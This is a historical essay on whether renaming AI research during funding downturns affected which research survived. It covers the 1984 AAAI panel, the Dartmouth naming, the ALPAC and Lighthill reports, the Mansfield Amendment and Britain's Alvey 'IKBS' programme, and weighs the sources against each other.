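# How Renaming During AI Winters Shaped Which Research Survived

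## What is an AI winter, and why would anyone rename their research?

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it fall sharply. Historians agree that one began in the late 1980s. Many also count an earlier one in the 1970s, though others dispute it. Around both dates, researchers, companies and funding agencies renamed much of the work, using terms such as "knowledge-based systems", "pattern recognition" and "machine learning". Some lines of research survived and others stopped. It is hard to tell whether renaming affected which ones survived, because a new name often came with a new sponsor or method.

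The phrase "AI winter" was in use by 1984, during a boom in AI. That year the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society in the United States, held a session at its annual conference on whether the boom would end badly. In the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, Drew McDermott of Yale University opens with a worst case set five years ahead. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a program run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to fund AI with promised military uses, collapses because its driverless vehicles fail. Japan gives up its own national project, the Fifth Generation. The startups fail, the big companies lose interest, funders turn against the whole field, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." McDermott then says that neither this scenario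 nor a milder version is very likely.

The other panelists disagreed about how such a collapse could happen. Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected it to start in large companies, which were staffing new AI groups with people who had read a book on AI. He predicted that the groups would disappoint and the companies' presidents would complain about AI to officials as senior as the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed the best-known commercial AI program of the day, considered four kinds of false expectation a customer might hold and could not see why any of them would lead to a refusal to fund research. He thought customers would just become better informed. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, expected a shakeout among the companies but steady government funding.

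Some people in the audience had already started renaming their work. One speaker, from a Fortune 50 company, described a group of four who did not claim to do AI. They were moving from the term "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI" altogether to keep expectations down. Schank would rather have heard that the company had some smart programmers working on hard problems. A mathematician who remembered the glut of PhDs in the late 1960s passed on a joke about finding something else to call yourself, and suggested "computer scientist". The company was dropping the word as a precaution while money was still plentiful, so a new name from these years is weak evidence of a funding cut.

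### A name written for a funder

"Artificial intelligence" was itself a new label for work that had begun under other names. In *Conjoined Twins* (2023), the historian Thomas Haigh treats it as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. He writes that it absorbed existing research on automata and neural networks.

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, chose the name "artificial intelligence". He and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had been collecting papers for a volume that Shannon wanted to call *Automata Studies*, a modest title that didn't hint at machine intelligence. Many of the papers disappointed McCarthy, so when he needed a name for a summer workshop he decided, as he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), to "nail the flag to the mast". In a review of the essay collection *The Question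 of Artificial Intelligence*, he added that he wanted to get away from "cybernetics", the study of how animals and machines steer themselves toward goals, and to avoid having to either follow or argue with its leading figure, Norbert Wiener. In *Oral History of John McCarthy*, he told Nilsson (2007) that he had to call it something and had a vague feeling of having heard the phrase before. These are memories from decades later, so any one of them may be unreliable.

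*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for a "2 month, 10 man study". Its premise was that one can in principle describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500, half of what McCarthy remembered requesting. The new name, "artificial intelligence", did little to change the research that summer. Fifty years later, McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that he had hoped to focus the participants' attention, but that they all had their own agendas and "weren't much deflected from them".

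After Dartmouth, the field needed far more money, which came from very few places. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Haigh, 2023) describes three leading American laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and one dominant sponsor, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. It backed groups its officials knew, without competitive review or asking for specific results, and the wider scientific establishment had almost no say. McCarthy's review credits the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had complained that the military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA offered to create an office for that science if Licklider would run it.

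An arrangement like that can end as quickly as it starts. AI groups also needed the most expensive computers available, and for decades they had little to sell, so they could not easily replace a sponsor who left.

The AI label becomes a risk when the field falls out of favor. Haigh points out in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that a brand lets people judge a thing by its associations when they have not examined the thing itself. A small project on, say, route planning could pass for a step toward thinking machines in good years, then take the blame in bad years when those machines never came. Schank's company presidents would be complaining about AI as a whole rather than one failed program, so a researcher whose own program worked well would have a reason to call it something else.

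### Symbols, networks and expert systems

Two approaches competed under the new name. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by coded rules. A symbolic program might store the statements that all birds have wings and that a robin is a bird, and derive that a robin has wings. The other approach, connectionism, uses neural networks, which are models with adjustable numerical weights instead of explicit statements. A training procedure sets the weights by running through examples.

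The 1955 proposal listed "Neuron Nets" among its topics. But McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who went on to found the leading laboratories, all came to favor symbols, and Newell later acknowledged that they had defined the field around them. By the early 1980s the leading textbooks left neural networks out. For roughly two decades, "AI" in American universities mostly meant symbolic AI, and the term didn't cover people who worked on networks, whether or not they had wanted to stop using it.

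The boom of the 1980s centered on one kind of symbolic program, the expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh (2024) explains how a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists and turned what they knew into candidate rules, which a general reasoning program then applied to test cases. When an answer was wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Mycin, from Stanford, diagnosed blood infections. John McDermott's XCON turned orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers into manufacturing configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and the company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

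Promoters in the 1980s often offered "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". The company that told the 1984 panel it was switching to "knowledge systems" was changing labels for the second time, because the first substitute had lost its appeal within a few years.

### From 1966 to the mid-1990s

The dates below come from Haigh's columns, and each marks a point at which money, attention or method shifted.

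| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1966 | A US government panel, ALPAC, publishes a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for it dries up. |
| 1969 | Minsky and Seymour Papert publish a book on the limits of simple neural networks. |
| 1973 | In Britain the Lighthill report attacks ambitious AI research. The US Congress bars ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance. |
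| 1979 | American AI researchers found the AAAI. |
| 1983 | DARPA launches the Strategic Computing Initiative. |
| 1984 | The AAAI holds its "Dark Ages" panel. |
| 1986 | Attendance at AI conferences peaks. Three researchers publish an influential method for training neural networks with several layers. |
| 1987 | At the end of the year DARPA abandons its autonomous land vehicle. Its computing research then turns toward high-performance machines. |
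| 1994 | The industry consortium behind Cyc, a huge attempt to encode everyday knowledge, starts to break up, and a private company takes the project over. |
| 1995 | A new standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig favors probabilistic methods and gives neural networks a chapter. |

The dates of both winters are uncertain. Haigh denies that there was one in the 1970s, citing the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group within the main American computing society. It rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. This is good evidence of interest in AI, but we can learn little from it about funding, since most of those members never had a large ARPA contract to lose. The start of the later winter is clear enough, but its end is not. Haigh (2024) found in *Between the Booms* that conference attendance kept falling until about 1999, by which time the methods in use had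 changed considerably.

### Three changes that "rebranding" runs together

Suppose that in 1988 a university laboratory has a program that uses 400 rules taken from mechanics to diagnose faults in helicopter gearboxes. DARPA funds it, and the renewal proposal is titled "An Expert System for Gearbox Diagnosis". The director hears that reviewers have lost interest in AI and drafts three alternative titles.

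In one draft only the title changes, which is renaming in the strict sense. "A Decision Aid for Gearbox Maintenance" proposes the same rules, staff and budget to the same DARPA office.

Another draft changes only the sponsor. It keeps the title and the work plan but goes to a company that flies crews out to oil rigs. The research is the same when the money arrives, but it may well change within a few years because the company wants its helicopters back in the air sooner and has no interest in theories of reasoning.

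In the last draft, the laboratory keeps its sponsor and the words "expert system" in the title but changes the work itself. It throws out the rules, hires a statistician and fits a model to recordings of gearbox vibration. If a research program is a line of work held together by shared problems and methods, the old program has ended even though the laboratory has survived.

Real cases are messier, but there are fairly good examples of each. In the 1990s programmers went on automating business processes with coded rules, much as expert systems had done, but called it "business logic", which is close to pure renaming. When ARPA's money for a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out, Peter Hart, a researcher there, moved into expert systems and later ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger. His sponsor and subject both changed, but his work was still called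 AI. After 1987 DARPA turned to high-performance computing, and its goal changed from logical to numerical processing. A laboratory that wanted this funding had to do different work, whatever name it used.

### What would have to be true for a name to decide survival?

The name decided the gearbox program's fate only if the retitled draft would have won the money and the original, identical in every other way, would have lost it. We can't run that comparison on the past, but we can look for conditions that should hold if the name mattered that much.

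For a new name to have saved a research project, someone who controlled money must have been refusing the work because it was called AI, and must have been willing to pay for the same work under another name. An ARPA officer who had visited the laboratory would recognize the 400 rules under any name, so renaming should have mattered more to people further from the work, such as a member of Congress or a company president. The new name must also have come before the decision to fund, and the work must have continued afterwards in recognizable form, since otherwise something new survived. Comparable groups that kept the old name must have done worse, with no simpler explanation, such as a product that customers wanted to buy.

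Much of the evidence about renaming is in files that few historians have opened. McCarthy's review points out that old proposals show what researchers hoped to do, while a funder's internal memoranda show what the agency thought it was funding. Without these records, it is easy to overestimate how much a name mattered.

In his 1987 memoir, McCarthy credits the name with helping to found the AI laboratory at MIT. He and Minsky took the idea to Jerry Wiesner, who ran MIT's electronics research laboratory, in 1958, and Wiesner was enthusiastic. Twenty years after the memoir, McCarthy told Nilsson the same story with an extra detail. They had asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch, and Wiesner added six graduate students, because he had already promised to support six mathematicians on a large military contract and had nothing for them to do. In that version, the money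 was there before anyone mentioned artificial intelligence, and another name might have worked as well.

For some years after Dartmouth, Newell and Simon called their work "complex information processing" rather than "artificial intelligence." They had arrived at Dartmouth with the most advanced programs of anyone there, and according to McCarthy, they used a different name because they were already established. Their university received less ARPA money than MIT and Stanford during the 1960s, but we would need ARPA's own memoranda to know whether the name had anything to do with it.

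## What was cut in the 1970s, and how did researchers respond?

AI and related fields lost funding from three sources. American agencies stopped paying for most machine translation after 1966. Congress limited the research that the Pentagon could fund. In Britain, funding for basic AI research largely disappeared after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile report on the field for the Science Research Council (SRC), which funded university science. Researchers took up several new names in the same years. The dates help show whether these names were responses to the cuts, because a name invented to escape a cut should appear after it, or at least after people could see it coming.

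### Machine translation

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded work on machine translation, mainly from Russian, for about a decade. In 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible grounds for funding such work. The work could be intellectually challenging and have some relevance to the funding agency's mission, or it could promise early savings or meet a practical need. The committee judged machine translation on the practical ground.

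Machine translation failed badly as a practical tool. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. After eight years, Georgetown University's project still needed people to correct the computer's output, and translating this way took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics were 21 percent slower and had 29 percent lower comprehension than readers of human translations.

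In the chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, the committee put government spending at some $20 million over ten years. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) reviewed the committee's accounts and thinks $12 million to $13 million is more accurate for American research on machine translation. The larger total included work abroad, a linguistics project with little connection to translation and, probably, a lot of computer equipment.

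Hutchins writes that the committee ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but some projects had ended before it reported. Those at the universities of Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962, and Harvard's stopped in 1964. Lehmann (1989), who had run the project at the University of Texas, praised Georgetown's achievements and complained that the committee had discredited the activity and stopped its funding. But by Hutchins's dates, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, which was before the committee first met, and Lehmann's project continued until 1975.

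### "Computational linguistics" came before the cut

The committee wanted some of the research to survive. In July 1966 Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science policy, wrote that people feared the report would end support for computational linguistics along with machine translation. Pierce had therefore drafted a separate request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year, preferably from the NSF, for four or five centers that would develop computer methods for studying language. The sum excluded work aimed at immediate practical use.

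He could point to a real result. Linguists had believed that syntax consisted of things like word order, word endings and intonation, and that most ordinary sentences had only one grammatical reading. Programs that listed every reading a grammar allowed had shown that these beliefs could not both be true. The request therefore changed the purpose of the work as well as its label, and changed the sponsor for much of it.

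The name "computational linguistics" predated the cuts. David Hays, who led the translation group at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, complained in 1960 that his group was "fretting under the MT label" (for machine translation) and had petitioned for a change. He wanted room for basic research and other applications, and thought translation was probably one of the least important. Hays coined "computational linguistics" in 1962, according to Hirst (2013) in *Computational Linguistics*. *Professional Society Formed* (1962), in *Mechanical Translation*, announced that researchers had founded the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics that June, with Hays as vice-president. He later served on ALPAC, the committee that recommended funding work under the name he had coined.

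In 1968 the association dropped "Machine Translation" from its name. Hirst writes that it did so "to avoid the taint" of the report. Walker, the association's president that year, remembers it differently in *A Society in Transition*. He recalls that members had already approved the shorter name at an "unofficial meeting" in 1963, but the vote didn't count because the change required a constitutional amendment. The main motive in 1968, he writes, was a belief that the field had to address more basic issues first. Members were also interested in other applications, such as information retrieval.

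The two accounts are partly compatible. The 1963 vote shows that many members wanted the change before ALPAC existed. But Walker also calls ALPAC's report a focal point of the controversy, and Hutchins writes that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was something to keep quiet about. The report may well have led members who had not cared much in 1963 to support the change.

The new name did not bring money quickly. Walker recalls that in the years that followed, the case for funding computational linguistics as a science seemed to "frighten rather than challenge" the agencies. They held back even though conditions were close to ideal for a rescue by renaming. The term was established, the scientific case was respectable, and the same committee that had condemned the old work backed computational linguistics.

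### Limits on military money

During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the military had too much power over university research, and Congress responded by requiring Pentagon-funded research to have a direct military purpose. The restrictions had nothing to do with AI's performance. Congress first passed such a limit in 1969, as an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield to the annual defense authorization act. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Haigh dates the provision covering ARPA to 1973. McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, places the Mansfield Amendment in the "early 1970s" and adds that later defense appropriation acts omitted it. Around the same time, ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

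Lighthill wrote his report in 1972, so it cannot have inspired the American law of 1969, although some accounts say it prompted American funders to ask harder questions. It may still have given American officials another argument for doing so.

Neither Haigh nor McCarthy says how much money AI lost. McCarthy, whose Stanford laboratory depended largely on ARPA money, remembers a push toward short-range projects. He writes that in 1990 people still referred to the work that one major American institution had done before the amendment, while its later projects had "sunk without a trace".

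Lenat (1978), *AI in the 80s*, shows how researchers coped. It is Douglas Lenat's account of a planning meeting that he, then a young AI researcher, attended with colleagues and funding agency officials, and he asked readers not to circulate it. Bill Woods, who worked on programs that understand English, advised people who cared about a research question to choose an application that could not work without an answer to it. Otherwise they would be tempted to skip the research and just meet the specifications. Another participant suggested an automated missile defense, preferring "an intelligent button to a dumb one". Both suggestions were ways to satisfy a sponsor who wanted applications without giving up the name "AI".

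At the same meeting, the researchers learned of a plan for about $4.5 million a year over five years. Roughly $3 million would be new money from ARPA, and the NSF would shift the rest from existing budgets. The officials behind the plan said ARPA's head, Robert Fossum, wanted to support basic AI research. They planned to approach him directly because the project managers below him were more nervous about work without a military mission. The limits seem to have made people inside the agency cautious even when its director was willing to spend.

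### Lighthill's commission

In Britain the argument was about AI itself. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes two main centers, Edinburgh and Sussex, both pressing the Science Research Council (SRC) for money to buy expensive American computers. In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to Lighthill, a Cambridge specialist in fluid dynamics who had never worked in AI. Lighthill's papers show that he spent 39 days on the job and charged £491.40 (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*).

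Flowers had asked for an independent view, but Agar shows that the SRC gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer". Haigh writes that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

Michie complained about procedure. In June 1972 the SRC published a review by its own computing committee that earmarked machine intelligence for more support. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, cites Flowers's preface to show that Flowers read this review in draft and then commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis. Flowers never referred Lighthill's report to the full council, so the SRC remained formally committed to the review it was ignoring. Michie had lost more than anyone and still resented it, but the favorable review is on record, so the British cut wasn't simply a case of experts losing faith in a field.

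### Why Lighthill rejected the bridge

Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) sorts the field into three categories by purpose. Category A, "Advanced Automation", covers machines meant to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading printed characters or assembling products. Category C covers computer models of the central nervous system, which researchers could test against findings from neurobiology and psychology. Category B stands for both "Bridge activity" and "Building Robots". Its robots, some of which existed only as programs, imitated human abilities such as hand-eye coordination without doing anyone's job. Researchers justified these robots by what they might contribute to A and C.

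Lighthill then argued that AI was a single field to fund only if B, the bridge between automation and brain modeling, succeeded. In his view, automation researchers had more in common with control engineers than with brain modelers, and the modelers had more in common with psychologists.

Lighthill thought research on general-purpose programs was failing, mainly because of what he called the "combinatorial explosion". Such a program has to search through possible combinations of the items in its knowledge base, and the number of combinations grows explosively as items are added. Ten choices at each of ten steps already produce ten billion sequences. Programmers could reduce the search by specifying which options a knowledgeable person would try, but this worked only for that particular problem, and Lighthill concluded that most of the intelligence had come from the programmer. After about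 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like good county club players, and they judged positions by a formula that people had built from human experience.

Lighthill hesitated over one program, which Terry Winograd had written at MIT to take typed English commands about colored blocks on an imaginary table. Some researchers told him that it had restored their faith in AI as a unified field, and he praised it at length in a postscript. But he expected the program to fail on any wider subject because of the same explosion, and he credited it mainly with advancing the study of how people use language, which belonged in category C.

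James Lighthill's 1973 report divided AI research into advanced automation (A), computer-based study of the central nervous system (C), and robot building as a bridge between the two (B). He predicted that over the next 25 years A and C would each become part of their fields of application, B would lose prestige and then funding, and the general concept of AI research would break apart. In effect, he told British researchers which descriptions of their work were safe from funding cuts.

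McCarthy objected that the scheme left out the science of AI. He saw AI as the study of what information and reasoning a problem requires, which is neither engineering nor biology. At a televised debate in London, he pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose own subject was turbulence, answered that it was time to give up on it. McCarthy regretted that the BBC cut the exchange, because it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

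Lighthill's account of what programs could do in 1972 was mostly fair, but he needed a further assumption to conclude that slow progress justified ending funding. The turbulence exchange suggests that few difficult sciences would have met his standard. The three-way map may not have been his own idea. Agar found that Michie had drawn much the same picture in a 1964 survey for the SRC, with two large areas joined by a bridge that he marked with a question mark.

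### The end of FREDDY

FREDDY was Edinburgh's robot, a camera and mechanical hand that could assemble simple objects. Michie writes that Lighthill asked to see it on a visit in 1972 but did not want anyone to operate it or explain it to him. The project lost its support in February 1973. Lighthill's report wasn't published until April, so publication can't have caused the cut, but the report had been circulating privately in government since the previous year. The published version leaves out all of Lighthill's specific comments on British work and contains no costed recommendations, so we don't know what he told the council about FREDDY. Michie doesn't say how much money was lost, but he writes that trained researchers left Britain as a result because they could find no funding there.

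The laboratory also had internal troubles. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had handled much of the administration, left for Bristol in 1970. Those who stayed quarreled over his duties and access to computers, and the university considered moving one group into a separate department. In 1982 Lighthill claimed his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by letting the university reorganize, with Michie sidelined. The computer scientist Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research that year and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

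Christopher Longuet-Higgins led the group that the university considered moving. He was a former professor of theoretical chemistry who had come to Edinburgh to study how the brain stores information. The SRC printed replies to Lighthill alongside the report, and in his, Longuet-Higgins largely agreed with Lighthill. His one real objection was that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. According to Bushell, Longuet-Higgins coined the term "cognitive science" in this reply, for work that used computers to understand the mind.

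"Cognitive science" fits the idea of a protective name better than any other from these years. It appeared in direct reply to the report, and it described work close to the category Lighthill had approved. But Longuet-Higgins had always regarded AI as a tool for studying the brain, so he didn't have to change his views or his research. He also needed less protection than most, because the Royal Society had made him a research professor in 1968, and he kept that post through his move to Sussex in 1974 and until he retired in 1988. The name may have helped younger people without such a post more. Edinburgh later had a Department of Cognitive Science, which Michie traces back to Longuet-Higgins's unit.

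### Was it a winter?

These cuts are the usual evidence for a first AI winter between 1974 and 1980. Haigh disputes this using two measures, SIGART membership and how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's large collection of English texts. SIGART's membership nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, after roughly doubling in the previous four years. Its parent society, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose steadily through the 1970s, but had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age.

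Like the membership figures, the count of mentions measures interest rather than funding, and a book attacking AI adds to it as much as one promoting it. SIGART also belonged to an American society, so its membership could keep growing while researchers were leaving Edinburgh. Haigh concedes that any slowdown in DARPA's funding hit a few elite laboratories hardest. He adds that people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which would explain why people remember a winter that most researchers in the field may not have noticed. Yearly budgets for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon would be a better test of funding than membership. Until someone assembles them, it looks as though funding was cut severely in Britain and tightened at a few American laboratories, while the field otherwise grew.

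Haigh's figures are more useful as evidence about names. They suggest that American researchers did not abandon the term "artificial intelligence" in large numbers, since it did not become rarer, while "cybernetics" and "automata" did in the same texts. When these researchers founded a national society in 1979, they named it the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

### Knowledge engineering and expert systems

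New names spread in America in the late 1970s for one branch of AI. In his 1978 notes, Lenat worried about a shortage of "Knowledge Acquisition Engineers", people who could draw out what specialists knew and put it into programs. He expected "expert rule-based programs", with rules from many specialists, to outperform people in some areas during the 1980s. He wrote that even with $100 million, the field would not have enough competent researchers to do the work, so he didn't regard money as the main obstacle. He was probably not using the new names to protect his work from a funding cut, since he played down the need for money and called the field "AI" throughout.

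Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading advocate of this approach, had given an invited paper at the 1977 international conference with both "artificial intelligence" and "knowledge engineering" in its title. He used the new term for a method within AI.

The method addressed the problem Lighthill had described. General-purpose programs were overwhelmed by the number of possible combinations, while programs with detailed knowledge of one subject did well. Lighthill had even cited Dendral, a Stanford program that Feigenbaum helped create to work out the structure of chemicals from laboratory readings, as an excellent example. The builders of expert systems and the field's best-known critic agreed about what worked, so the new vocabulary can be explained on technical grounds, without the funding cuts. It was promoters in the 1980s who used "expert systems" as a less controversial substitute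 for "artificial intelligence", at a time when money was plentiful and there had been no recent American cut.

Funders also chose names. Eamon Barrett of the NSF told the 1978 meeting that his program supported AI under the title "Intelligent Systems" with a budget of $2.5 million. Computer vision received $800,000 of that year's money and natural language $750,000. "Knowledge Based Systems" received $200,000, mainly for a single project in molecular genetics, so a researcher who adopted that label to please Barrett would have competed for one of the smaller shares. The researchers in the room knew that "Intelligent Systems" meant AI. The title may have made the program easier to defend to Barrett's superiors or to Congress, but Lenat's notes don't include a reason for the choice.

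## How did British AI return under another name, and what did the name leave out?

In April 1983 the British government agreed to put £200 million into a five-year program of computing research, with industry to add £150 million. AI was one of the four main subjects of this Alvey Programme, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS). Two people who knew the program well later wrote that its founders chose this name to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". One of the two, Donald Michie, whose robot project at Edinburgh had lost its support in 1973, also claimed that the thinking behind the name affected which research got money, and that machine learning lost out. British AI clearly revived under the new name, but the evidence for his claim about machine learning is thin.

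### Who chose the name?

Luke Georghiou, who helped evaluate the program between 1983 and 1990, wrote in 2018 that by 1981 a group of leading AI academics were ready to rehabilitate their subject. They wanted a name that escaped the taint of Lighthill's review and was tighter than "expert systems", the label then in use. They came up with IKBS, which Georghiou thinks may be one of the most obviously committee-designed terms ever. Brian Oakley, the program's director, called these academics the "artificial intelligentsia".

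Michie blamed the program's officials and their academic advisers from outside AI. In his account, they were so sensitive to Lighthill's ideas that they launched the program in "scrupulous avoidance" of the term AI. Georghiou describes the same motive but attributes it to AI researchers. The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's *AI in the UK* (2018) also credits the name to AI researchers, but its history of the program draws heavily on the evaluation that Georghiou co-wrote, so it isn't independent evidence.

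The dates support Georghiou. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a thesis based on interviews with 61 people, describes lobbying that began before Japan presented its Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in 1981. Michie and Robert Kowalski, a leading advocate of logic programming, had already urged the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), the successor to the body that commissioned the Lighthill report, to lead a national effort in the area. In January 1982 a workshop at Abingdon proposed a national program with IKBS at its head. *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) reports that the first formal proposals went to a SERC subcommittee in May 1982. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom put forward a larger version that September.

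So the name was in use before the Alvey Programme had any officials. Researchers probably offered it and officials were glad to accept it. Michie's 1990 article doesn't mention that he had been one of the lobbyists.

The new name can't have fooled many of the people involved. Keliher describes IKBS as what people had formerly called artificial intelligence, and one of the division's advisory groups was a "special interest group" in AI. The name may have been more useful with ministers and company directors who remembered only that Lighthill had been against AI, but nobody has produced a memorandum showing that it changed any of their minds.

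### Why the money came back

Japan's announcement is the obvious reason for the new money. In its statement to Parliament, the government cited "mounting concern in the industry at the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). According to Keliher, people had seen AI since Lighthill as a fanciful subject with little commercial future, but the Japanese project and DARPA's work in America did much to change that view.

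The same alarm led to funding for the program's other three subjects, microchips, software engineering and the "man-machine interface", none of which had to recover from a hostile report. The Alvey committee also demoted IKBS from the leading place the Abingdon workshop had given it. Even so, the division had spent about £33 million by June 1987, against an original estimate of £26 million. The new name may have made it easier to include AI in the program, but the program would have existed without that name.

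### Michie's argument about selection

Michie starts from Lighthill's picture of AI as a bridge between automation and the study of the brain. He writes that officials continued to believe they could properly support work at either end but not the bridge itself. When they wanted to pay for adventurous computing research in the 1980s, they needed subjects they could defend without mentioning the bridge. Michie tentatively suggests that IKBS was a way to do this.

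Planning and search were acceptable because operations research, the mathematical study of how to schedule and allocate resources, already dealt with similar problems. Logic programming was also acceptable because a computer scientist might want it simply as a better way to write software. The programmer writes facts and rules in formal logic, and the computer derives the answers. Michie thought machine learning could not easily be included unless officials openly broke with Lighthill.

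He doesn't explain why learning was different. It was probably because his case for it relied on a finding from psychology about what experts can and cannot say, and Lighthill had discouraged that kind of bridge between psychology and software design. If so, the restriction came from what officials thought they could justify, and they might have applied it whatever the field was called.

Martin Lam (1990), a former civil servant whose article Michie was answering, was much kinder to Lighthill but gave this part of the argument some support. He thought IKBS fit Lighthill's category of practical automation well, because such systems relied on knowledge that people had organized for them.

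### Rule induction

Michie cited rule induction, a form of machine learning that derives rules from past decisions, as an example of what the program missed. He argued that building expert systems from interviews with specialists fails for highly practiced skills, because people lose the ability to describe a skill as it becomes automatic.

He borrows an illustration from the psychologist Michael Posner. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds with hardly any mistakes. The same typist needs several minutes to fill in a blank diagram of the keyboard in alphabetical order, and is likely to make mistakes. Often the typist can place a letter only by starting to type it and noticing where the finger goes. A programmer who needed the layout would do better to have the typist type a sentence containing every letter and record which keys went down.

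Rule induction does the same for decisions. Suppose a bank has 1,000 old loan applications, each listing the applicant's income, debts and years in the job, along with the loan officer's decision. The program finds the question that best separates approvals from refusals, perhaps whether debts exceed half of income. It splits the applications by the answer, then repeats the process within each group until nearly all the applications in a group have the same decision. Each path through the questions is a rule, which the program derives without anyone having to question the loan officer.

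People can read the rules afterwards. Michie reports that clients' specialists valued the rules as documentation, and that the resulting programs could often justify a decision more fully than the expert whose decisions they had learned from.

His main commercial example was BMT, a system of more than 30,000 rules that the company Brainware installed for Siemens in 1989. He called it the largest expert system in the world. He said that every AI company he knew of that was making money after paying off its debts and research costs relied mainly on induction. In several cases, the clients gained millions of dollars a year.

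Michie had a stake in induction, since his own institute's press published the book he recommends on it. He wrote that nobody could feasibly have built BMT by interviewing experts. Yet Lam estimates that Digital Equipment's XCON and its companion program had close to 20,000 to 30,000 rules, and engineers had written those by hand. That took nearly ten years, so Michie's better argument is speed. He says that programmers using induction usually produced more than 100 lines of installed code a day.

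Rule induction survived without Alvey's help, as Michie himself stresses. British officials' choice of words could hardly have affected what Siemens, a German company, bought. At worst, the program failed to support a method that was doing well elsewhere.

### What the program paid for

The way Alvey organized the IKBS division fits Michie's claim. The division had research clubs for knowledge-based systems, logic-based environments, declarative architectures (computer designs suited to programs written as statements rather than step-by-step instructions), speech and natural language, and vision. Machine learning had no club, and no heading in the accounts that Keliher reproduces.

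| IKBS heading | Spending reported in June 1987 (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 16.9 |
| Research | 7.9 |
| Logic programming | 3.7 |
| Demonstrators | 3.1 |
| Awareness | 1.3 |

Half the money went to computer architecture, which Georghiou describes as effectively a separate program. Logic programming got nearly a quarter of the remaining £16 million. Any work on learning would probably have had to compete with several other subjects for money under the general research heading.

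But the division could have funded learning without giving it its own heading. Rules that a program derives from old loan files are stored knowledge as much as rules from an interview are. The Alvey committee defined an IKBS as a system that "uses inference to apply knowledge to perform a task", which covers knowledge from any source. A learning project could therefore have belonged to the club for knowledge-based systems.

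The grant applications would be a better test. By 1985 the division had received 158 applications for work on its research themes and approved 72, but Keliher does not break these figures down by subject. If the division rejected learning proposals much more often than others of similar quality, Michie would have a good case. If researchers submitted few learning proposals, the evidence would be harder to interpret, because they might have thought the name excluded such work, or Britain might have had few people to do it.

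Vision research is hard to reconcile with Michie's account. Lighthill had been especially doubtful about vision when he criticized robot research, yet it got its own club. One project, by British Aerospace, GEC, Plessey and Queen Mary College, cost £1.25 million and tried to build three-dimensional descriptions of objects from moving images. Speech recognition also got money, although Lighthill had written that large spending on machines to recognize ordinary speech was "wholly wasted".

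Michie could reply that vision had military uses, so officials could defend it without mentioning AI, but they could have defended learning in much the same way. Lam points out that machines for reading print, which Lighthill had approved of, involve some learning, because someone has to train them on the letters they get wrong.

Japan's example is a simpler explanation for the pattern of spending. Nicholas Ostler, the government official responsible for IKBS from 1988 to 1990, writes in *The Alvey Programme* (1990) that the Japanese project was always strongest in computer architecture and logic programming, the two technical subjects with their own headings in the British accounts. A program set up to respond to Japan would have favored them whatever its AI division was called. Ostler also mentions that Alvey left out database research because Britain had few companies making database software,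 so a subject could be left out for reasons unrelated to Lighthill.

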